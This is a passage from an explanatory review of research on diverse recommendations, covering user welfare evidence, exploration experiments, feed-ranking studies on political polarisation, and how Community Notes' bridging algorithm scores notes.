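Language models can also re-rank products or adjust a recommender's settings. *LLM-Enhanced Reranking for Complementary Product Recommendation* (2025) used one agent to add variety and another to improve accuracy when suggesting products that go with a purchase. The entropy of the products' text, a measure of diversity, rose by at least 2% at the top position, but in longer lists diversity sometimes fell below that of the original recommender. This did not happen when the variety agent was used alone. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), agents chose how to combine the predictions that narrow down the candidates. Their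 choices significantly raised two measures of engagement and one of diversity compared with settings that engineers had already tuned. A platform whose current settings can be improved may therefore be able to gain some variety without losing engagement.

### Letting users choose

Users can adjust several of these methods directly. For example, a variety slider can change λ in MMR, so a listener can get similar songs while working and a broader mix at the weekend. Unlike YouTube's intent model, a slider doesn't require guessing what the person wants, but it only helps people who find and use it.

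People can also change the data that a recommender learns from. YouTube, for example, lets them pause, edit or delete their watch history. Deleting a few videos from it can stop a passing interest from filling the home page. If they delete the whole history, a recommender has to rely more on what is popular, so they may get a wider range of topics but more of the videos that everyone else gets.

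## Are users better off with more diverse recommendations?

More diverse recommendations could relieve boredom and introduce people to things they come to love, or waste their time on things they don't want. Companies can't easily tell which is happening from what they usually measure. Return visits are better evidence than clicks, and surveys add the user's own judgement. Researchers get closest to measuring user welfare when they first find out what people want and then check whether a recommender helps them choose it.

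Modestly varied recommendations do fairly well in tests of retention and in some surveys, but few researchers have drawn conclusions about users' welfare. Zielnicki and colleagues, for example, estimated how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds but declined to claim an effect on welfare.

### Clicks

More diverse recommendations often get fewer clicks. In *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026), 22 people could switch a film recommender between two modes over 53 days. The standard mode ranked titles by predicted appeal, while the diverse mode used maximal marginal relevance (MMR) to combine 60% genre-diverse titles with 40% personalised ones. People clicked on 65.37% of recommendations in the standard mode and 62.07% in the diverse mode.

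Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation when they can choose, but their evidence is weak. Even if the 1,867 recommendations they recorded were independent and evenly split between the modes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Participants also decided when to switch, so they may have turned on the diverse mode after running out of obvious choices. How often participants chose each mode would be better evidence of their preferences than clicks, but Slokom and Bellogin don't report it.

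A change's effect on early clicks can also be the opposite of its later effect, as Pinterest's test of a less varied feed showed. If tastes develop as slowly as Knight's model assumes, some benefits of variety would take years to appear.

### Do people with broad tastes stay longer?

Anderson and colleagues found a strong link between varied listening on Spotify and both staying subscribed and starting to pay. They checked which of tens of millions of subscribers active in July 2018 were still active a year later. Generalists, who listened to varied music, were more likely to have stayed than specialists, who listened more narrowly, when both had played a similar number of songs. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for generalists. Generalists on the free version were also more likely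 to start paying. Among the most active free users, extreme generalists did so at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for extreme specialists.

This correlation doesn't show that adding variety makes people stay. Suppose a service has 1,000 music lovers and 1,000 casual listeners. Of the music lovers, 80% are generalists and 90% stay for the year. Of the casual listeners, 20% are generalists and 60% stay. Even if variety has no effect within either group, 84% of generalists will stay, compared with 66% of specialists, because most generalists are music lovers. Comparing people who play the same number of songs doesn't fully solve this problem, since one of two such people may be an enthusiast while the other just wants background noise. Anderson and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation themselves.

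In their data, listeners whose music became more varied over the year generally played more from their own collections and playlists, and less from radio, charts and personalised or editorial playlists. This is another reason for caution, because even if variety does keep people on Spotify, it may do so only when they look for it themselves.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment that varied the ranking method, not the diversity of the recommendations. For one week, Spotify reordered seven playlists, one per decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, for 540,000 users of its free version. One ranking started with the most popular songs, and another with the songs closest to the user's past listening. Ranking by closeness instead of popularity raised the number of songs played by 25.66% among specialists and 10.03% among generalists. Skips also rose, by 2.89% among specialists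 and 4.71% among generalists. A third ranking, from a neural network trained to predict whether a listener would finish a song, barely increased plays further but cut specialists' skips by 9.76%.

In the experiment, close matching helped specialists most, at least for a week. Anderson and colleagues explain that diversity is difficult to test directly because a varied selection can be anything from carefully curated to random. If people disliked the selection they were given, it might only be because the researchers had chosen the wrong kind of variety.

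Better evidence on retention comes from platforms that changed how they diversify recommendations. YouTube did this when it tested intent-based re-ranking and found a small gain in daily users. Because the test was randomised, differences in users' personality or enthusiasm can't explain the gain.

### Giving unfamiliar videos a chance

Exploration could also help users indirectly, by finding good videos that a service would otherwise neglect. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test would miss this benefit because both groups share one catalogue, so any hits that exploration creates reach the control group too.

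Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a certain 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users would see only a different 5%. They kept each creator's videos in the same group. They also kept the shares of users and videos equal, because if 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each new video would get too little attention to matter.

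The control group got the usual system. In the treatment group, the system reserved some places for videos that were new or had few positive interactions, choosing ones similar to what the user had watched before. Once a video passed a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for these places. The researchers counted only interactions after that point, so a video couldn't count as a success just because the system had promoted it.

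| Positive interactions after the help ended | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

After three months, about 50% more videos had passed each of the high thresholds. The gain was about as large at 10 million interactions as at 10,000, so exploration seems to have found future hits as well as modest successes. The difference in early successes also widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the treatment group making more videos that found an audience.

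#### Taking videos away

Having more successful videos doesn't necessarily make users happier. To examine the link, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment in which they hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in the treatment group. Each user's hidden videos stayed the same throughout but varied from user to user, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system also retrieved extra candidates to replace the hidden ones, so the ranking model had as many videos to choose from as before.

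The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and it fell further when the researchers hid more videos. The drop grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the loss of videos that would have passed the interaction threshold. Su and colleagues infer that exploration, which adds such videos, should satisfy more users.

However, "satisfied" here means a model predicted that the user would give a positive answer to a satisfaction survey. If the model wrongly predicts positive answers from compulsive viewers, the count will include people who regret the time they spent.

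The inference also uses the loss from removing items to estimate the gain from adding them, and the two may differ in size. In Peng and colleagues' model, the best of ten films has an expected value of 2.93 when values follow an exponential distribution. Removing five films lowers this to 2.28, a loss of 0.65, but adding five raises it only to 3.32, a gain of 0.39. Random removal also takes away videos that people already love, while exploration adds new videos. Su and colleagues caution that the proportional relationship may hold only for a certain range of catalogue sizes and that the benefit may level off.

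#### Exploring through the ranking model

Su and colleagues then tested a different form of exploration for six weeks, using a method called a neural linear bandit. It is a version of Thompson sampling that ranks videos by randomly drawn scores. For a given user and video, the variance of the score is

variance = σ² × φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

Here φ is a list of numbers that the ranking model computes to describe the pairing, Σ summarises the pairings in the training data, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. If φ were the number 1, Σ would be roughly the number of past examples, n, and the variance would be σ²/n.

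The researchers set σ² to 10 and used the method to predict whether a user would finish a video. Suppose the model's central estimate is 50%. In the simplified case, about two-thirds of the draws would fall between 38% and 62% with 40 past examples, and between 49% and 51% with 4,000. A little-known video will therefore sometimes outrank a familiar one with a slightly higher estimate.

Compared with the usual ranking, the bandit raised positive interactions with recent videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. This is some of the best evidence that individual variety and satisfaction can increase together, because the researchers assigned users at random and measured both.

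The bandit test still doesn't prove that variety caused the satisfaction. Su and colleagues suggest that users may simply like fresh videos on this service. The gain can hardly have come from a larger supply of hits, since the two groups shared a catalogue and each had only 0.3% of the platform's traffic. The test supports exploration, but it doesn't confirm the inference from the removal experiment.

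### When people stay up later

More use can be a bad sign if people would rather have stopped. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

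The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign worked as accidental exploration. The recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When these people responded to the reminders, the system learned of their interest and adjusted their feeds. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% over the next eight weeks, while the share of book videos fell by 2.4%. Categories that often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most.

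The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's learning directly, and they acknowledge that the celebrities may also have made people more attached to the app. A general attachment to the app is less likely, though, because viewing of live streams, which a different system handles, did not change.

The feed had improved by the measures platforms normally use, since people spent more time on it and watched more of what it recommended, but it had got worse by the campaign's own aim. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being, so the effect on welfare is unknown. Some viewers may have been awake anyway and enjoyed the better selection. But a company that judged exploration by time spent would count an extra hour awake at 3 a.m. as a success, and tests of diverse recommendations have the same problem.

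### What users say

Surveys can measure whether people like recommendations separately from whether they use them. In 2005, Ziegler and colleagues asked 2,125 members of BookCrossing, an online community of readers, to judge a list of ten recommended books. The researchers built each list from 50 candidates by combining a ranking for predicted appeal with a ranking for dissimilarity to the books already on the list. The weight on dissimilarity ranged from 0% to 90%. Some lists came from a recommender that looks for similar readers, and others from one that looks for similar books.

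Members rated the individual books lower, on average, as the lists became more varied. But overall satisfaction with the lists based on similar books rose at first, peaked at a weight of about 40%, and then fell. At 90%, it was lower than for the original list. Satisfaction with the lists based on similar readers did not change significantly.

Members' interest in the individual books and the variety they saw in the list both helped predict how much they valued the list as a whole. This supports the idea that ten good suggestions can make a poor list if they are too alike. The evidence for the peak is modest, because it was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. Members were also judging books that most of them had not yet read.

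#### News two days later

In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner compared satisfaction and clicks across different news feeds in an experiment with 166 readers. Participants first saved at least five articles. Two days later, some got a feed in which 70% of the articles resembled those they had saved, while others got a feed in which 30% did.

Clicks per person fell from 5.85 to 5.51 with the familiar feed and from 5.75 to 4.06 with the unfamiliar one. The difference between these falls has a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual 5% threshold, although Kasangu and colleagues call the difference not significant. Satisfaction with the chosen articles was 4.15 out of 5 for the familiar feed and 4.34 for the unfamiliar one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unfamiliar feed seems to have reduced clicks without making people less satisfied with what they chose.

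People can be satisfied with the few articles they choose even if most of the feed bores them, so satisfaction with those articles doesn't measure satisfaction with the whole feed. Participants also judged the two feeds equally diverse, so the experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar news than about varied news.

#### Broad film recommendations

The effect of diverse recommendations may depend on a person's habits. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* with 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. They grouped users by whether they had rated a wide or narrow range of films, then randomly assigned each user to one of three home pages.

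One page stayed the same. Another had an extra row of broad recommendations at the top, drawn from 24 clusters of similar films. The third had a similar row with a slider that let people choose among five levels of diversity. The experiment ran for six weeks, and the researchers followed users for three months after removing the new features. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference from the unchanged page that is significant at the 5% level.

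| | Unchanged page | Broad row | Broad row with slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users with narrow habits** | | | |
| Logins during the test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3* |
| Logins afterwards | 4.3 | 5.7* | 6.2* |
| Films saved per visit, afterwards | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| **Users with broad habits** | | | |
| Logins during the test | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Films saved per visit, during the test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69* |
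| Films saved per visit, afterwards | 0.88 | 0.52* | 0.81 |

Users with narrow habits logged in more often, but those with broad habits saved fewer films to watch later. A broad row may offer little to someone who already finds unusual films, and it may push better-matched suggestions further down the page.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Sun and colleagues tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The films people rated also became barely more varied, so it isn't clear that the extra logins led to broader viewing.

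Sun and colleagues also surveyed 219 of the users. Among those with narrow habits, average satisfaction was 3.20 out of 5 with the unchanged page, 3.44 with the broad row and 3.32 with the slider. Among those with broad habits, it was 3.50, 3.66 and 3.61. The researchers found that the broad row was associated with higher satisfaction than the slider, which suggests that some people prefer to have variety chosen for them. Neither perceived diversity nor perceived accuracy significantly predicted satisfaction.

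In the survey, users with broad habits were more satisfied, even though in the logs the new features seemed to help them less. People who already enjoy exploring may like having the option even when it doesn't help them find more to watch.

### Checking choices against preferences

Researchers don't have to rely on clicks or general satisfaction if they know what a person wants before that person sees any recommendations. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) took this approach in an online experiment that used lotteries instead of products. The experiment didn't vary diversity, but it shows how to measure whether recommendations serve users and whether users can tell when they do.

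Schleef measured each participant's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed sum they would consider as good as a 50% chance of winning $10. Participants then made 20 choices from lists of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other ranked them by that value minus the expected cost to an imaginary platform, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

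Suppose Ana would accept $4 in place of a 50% chance of $10. By Schleef's formula, a guaranteed $5 is worth 0.59 to her and costs the platform 0.50. A lottery that pays $5 or $10 with equal chances is worth 0.80 and costs 0.75. The first algorithm ranks the lottery higher, but the second ranks the guaranteed $5 higher because its value minus its cost is larger (0.09 versus 0.05), even though the lottery never pays Ana less than $5.

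The 284 participants in the analysis chose the top item 44.6% of the time with the first algorithm and 21.3% with the second, which means that many noticed something was wrong. Even so, the lotteries they chose with the second algorithm paid $0.70 less on average and, given their attitude to risk, were worth $0.57 less to them.

Participants then got $1, which they could spend to improve their chances of having a particular algorithm for another ten rounds. They knew the algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". On average, they were willing to pay $0.14 for the one that served them better. The amount a participant would pay was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

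That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, which would pay off only if having it was worth more than $2, and in money terms it never was. Someone who understood both algorithms perfectly could therefore have paid nothing, so low payments don't show that people failed to recognise the better one. But people who did pay didn't pay in proportion to their gains, which suggests that they had only a rough sense of its value.

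A similar experiment could test diversity by asking people what range of films they want, then checking what they choose from varied and narrow lists. But people can't state a preference for a kind of film they have never seen, so the experiment wouldn't test one of the main arguments for variety, which is that it can introduce people to new favourites. To test that, researchers would have to ask again after people had watched the films.

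### Who gains, and how much variety is too much?

The results from Spotify and MovieLens seem to conflict. Close matching helped specialists most on Spotify, yet people with narrow habits returned to MovieLens more often when it gave them broad recommendations. One likely reason is that MovieLens showed the broad films in a separate row alongside the usual recommendations, so people could ignore them, whereas each ranking on Spotify determined which songs the playlist contained. The tests also measured different outcomes, and a specialist may play more familiar songs this week yet still return more often to a service that offers surprises.

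Narrow recommendations aren't always a problem for users. When Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 MovieLens users before their experiment, 12 of the 16 who discussed the matter said they had felt pigeonholed by recommendations. But of the ten who expressed a clear attitude, six were neutral and thought that either narrow or broad recommendations could be useful, depending on the situation. Someone who wants a film like the one they watched last night loses time if the service recommends a wide variety instead.

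Exploration also helps some people more than others. The first users to see an untested video are more likely to get a bad one, while later users are shown the videos that did well. Creators whose videos would otherwise have gone unseen benefit too. A platform can report a gain for its users as a whole even if some of them, such as those who watch mostly new uploads, are shown more than their share of untested videos.

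Small increases in diversity have worked best so far. In the book study, users were most satisfied when no more than about three of the ten original recommendations had changed. YouTube also gained the most daily users with very light diversification, whereas stronger diversification on the pass Culture app sharply reduced clicks.

These figures don't establish how many unfamiliar items a list should have. The same method affected Ziegler and colleagues' two recommenders differently, even though the books and the community of readers were the same. A platform would have to test several levels of variety on its own users and follow them long enough to see who comes back and whether those people are glad they returned.

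## Does diverse recommendation reduce political division?

Showing Democrats more posts by Republicans makes their feeds more varied, but it may not change their opinions or their feelings about Republicans. Researchers therefore separate three outcomes: what people see, what they know or believe, and how they feel about their opponents. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one.

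Researchers usually measure political division with a "feeling thermometer," on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If Ana, a Democrat, gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25, the gap between her ratings is 50 points. Commonality and the RADio measures describe only the content people get, so they can't detect a change in this gap.

### Why variety might help, backfire or change nothing

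The chance encounters that Sunstein thought democracy needed could also correct mistaken beliefs about opponents. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) discuss "surprising validators", credible sources that endorse an idea people associate with the other side. For example, a conservative might take a carbon tax more seriously if a conservative economist recommended it.

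But people may respond to opposing views by holding their own more firmly. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) includes both reactions in a simulation. In the simulation, more varied exposure reduces division when people mostly move towards the views they meet, but increases it when they mostly recoil from opponents. The simulation can't be used to determine which reaction is more common because its numbers do not come from data, and researchers dispute how often people recoil.

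Variety may also change very little. People often skip what they disagree with, and many have been loyal to a party for decades.

### The first experiments

In October 2017, Bail and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,652 people in the US, according to a table of earlier research in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025). The treatment was to follow an automated Twitter account that retweeted messages from the other political side. After a month, Republicans had become substantially more conservative, while the change among Democrats was not statistically significant.

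Levy (2021) asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. Stray and colleagues report that this slightly reduced affective polarisation, by 0.96 points on the thermometer scale.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because Bail and colleagues measured political opinions, while Levy's 0.96-point change was in feelings. A Republican could become surer that taxes are too high while disliking Democrats a little less. The treatments also differed, and a news article may be easier to accept than a stream of tweets from political opponents.

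During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on larger experiments. Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. Neither experiment had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

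The Meta experiments show that a platform can change people's feeds without changing their political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about the effect of seeing posts from political opponents, because neutral posts can replace the like-minded posts that move down a feed, and a chronological feed still shows mostly posts from accounts the user chose to follow.

### Slanted and balanced videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested variety more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage.

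In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose the next from four recommendations that the researchers had taken from YouTube. A balanced system offered two videos from the same side as the last video and two from the other side, while a slanted system offered three from the same side and one from the other. Participants watched up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

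The slanted system raised the share of like-minded videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But it had little effect on opinions, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The only significant effects were in the third experiment, where the slanted system made conservatives 0.03 more conservative about the minimum wage, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on trust in the media or on feelings about the other party.

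One reason may be that the two groups watched similar videos. Each person made at most four choices, so an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points means about a quarter to half of an extra like-minded video per person. The slant also followed the last video watched, so anyone who picked the single opposing video was then recommended three more from that side. The experiments are good evidence that a moderate tilt in recommendations does little in one sitting, but not that several years of one-sided recommendations have no effect.

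In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed series of videos from one side, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although moderates' opinions did depend on which side's videos they watched. Liu and colleagues warn that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group.

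A longer study of real YouTube use had a similar result. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 2,000 people that nudged frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the Meta experiments, people had already used the algorithmic feed before researchers took it away. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

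Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions or feelings. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, because this comparison included about three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting influence through the accounts it leads people to follow. People who switched it on were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account, and posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. This could help explain why a chronological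 feed had no effect in the Meta study. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to the algorithm.

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm cut news organisations' share of posts from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised that of political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It also raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. Yet the change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, but there is no sign that this modest increase in opposing posts changed Democrats' minds.

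### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A feed can show people calm arguments or insults from political opponents, and most measures of diversity count the two the same way. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds instead of the balance between parties. Their experiment ran on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants who had installed a browser extension.

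The extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.

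*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed results.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
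| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness, in surveys within the feed | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

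The size of the thermometer effects is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for having fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size, although the estimates may be too imprecise to show a difference.

In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says the team was concerned about censorship, so it didn't remove any posts. Participants could still find the hostile posts by scrolling far enough.

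An earlier version of Piccardi and colleagues' study reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds in the published study spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A platform that made its feeds cleaner might therefore lose a little engagement.

### Five new feeds for six months

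Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. They invited other researchers to propose new ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. A browser extension then changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in the US between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds stayed the same.

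The main outcome was an index that combined the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people were having friends from the other party. The table gives changes in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Algorithm | People | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
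| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | No significant change |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change |
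| Add News | 1,444 | Added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

For all five algorithms together, the reduction in polarisation was 0.027 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between the parties on the thermometer narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the average rise in the US of about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that trend.

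The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. If Ana's ratings changed from 75 and 25 to 74 and 25.5, her gap would shrink by 1.5 points, but only half a point would come from warmer feelings towards Republicans. Trust in other people in general also rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which is better evidence of social cohesion than the narrower gap. The researchers found no effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

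Add News, the closest of the five to ordinary diversification, reduced polarisation but lowered an index of users' experiences on social media by 0.068 SD. Challenging Stereotypes lowered the index by 0.064 SD, while the algorithm that also pushed down toxic posts had no significant effect on it. More varied political content may therefore improve feelings between parties while making the feed less pleasant.

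The effect on time spent varied by platform, with people spending 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. X could perhaps reduce hostility without users spending less time there. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

These results need to be replicated. The effect on polarisation was significant at the usual 5% level, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The five algorithms may also differ less than they appear to in the table, since all five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation and the two "Uprank Bridging" versions were statistically indistinguishable.

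### Which changes affected feelings?

The experiments differ in what they changed and what they measured. A dash means the results described above do not include that outcome.

| Experiment | Change | Opinions or knowledge | Feelings about opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Tweets from the other side | Republicans more conservative | – |
| Levy | News from the other side | – | Slightly better |
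| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted videos | Little change | No consistent change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | More conservative | No change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | – | Better |
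| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms | No gain in news knowledge | Slightly better |

Feelings improved in two experiments that reduced hostility and in two that added news from a wider range of outlets. Stray and colleagues' experiment did both, so it is counted twice. Feelings did not improve when researchers only removed like-minded sources or switched to chronological order. This suggests that the tone and quality of the added posts matter at least as much as how many come from each side. But the experiments ran on different platforms in different years, so this comparison is less reliable than a single experiment that varied both tone and political balance.

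### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on opposing sides approve of, so it can choose very different posts than a method that adds variety would. Suppose a feed has room for two of three posts about immigration: an angry one from the left, an angry one from the right, and a report that readers on both sides find useful. If engineers measure variety by political side, the two angry posts make the most diverse pair, but a bridging system would rank the report first.

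The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, reports that Meta also uses a bridging algorithm for its notes.

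#### How Community Notes scores a note

The system turns ratings into numbers, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i(u) is how generous the rater is. f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. The system learns these positions from the ratings alone, by placing people close together when they rate the same notes similarly. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of f(u) and f(n) is positive and the predicted rating rises. i(n) is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everyone's positions, and it is the main score X uses to decide whether to show the note.

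Suppose raters on the left have a position of −1, raters on the right have a position of +1, and μ + i(u) is 0.3 for everyone. Nine people on the left rate Note A helpful, and one person on the right rates it not helpful. To match these ratings, the formula needs

left: 0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 1

right: 0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2i(n) = 1, so i(n) is 0.2 and f(n) is −0.5. On each side, four of Note B's five raters find it helpful, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

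| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Under majority rule (at least 84% helpful) | Shown | Not shown |
| Helpfulness score, i(n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Under bridging (score of at least 0.40) | Not shown | Shown |

In this simplified case, each side counts equally no matter how many raters it has, so one person on the right offsets nine on the left. The real system estimates all the positions at once and pulls every value slightly towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings. It also uses other models and checks, such as excluding notes whose position is too far from zero. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that a new note has the status "Needs More Ratings" and that only Community Notes contributors can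 see it until it passes.

Ordinary recommenders use the same kind of formula to personalise what each user sees. The formula predicts that Ana, who is on the left, would rate Note A 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 and Note B 0.8. An ordinary recommender would show her Note A because it fits her position. Community Notes leaves that fit out of its scores, so it selects Note B for everyone. Bridging may therefore increase shared exposure without making anyone's feed more varied.

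#### Did bridging make the raters less divided?

X replaced majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply split into two camps. A measure of how neatly their ratings of one another divided them into opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

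Although partisanship fell, the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that new contributors may have rated notes "not helpful" as an easy way to earn the right to write notes, because pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking a source.

Ten outside evaluators judged 160 of the notes and gave higher average scores to the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and Community Notes was growing at the time. Results were similar for people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain them, but other changes at X could. The researchers measured how contributors rated notes, not how they felt about the other party.

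### What bridging leaves out

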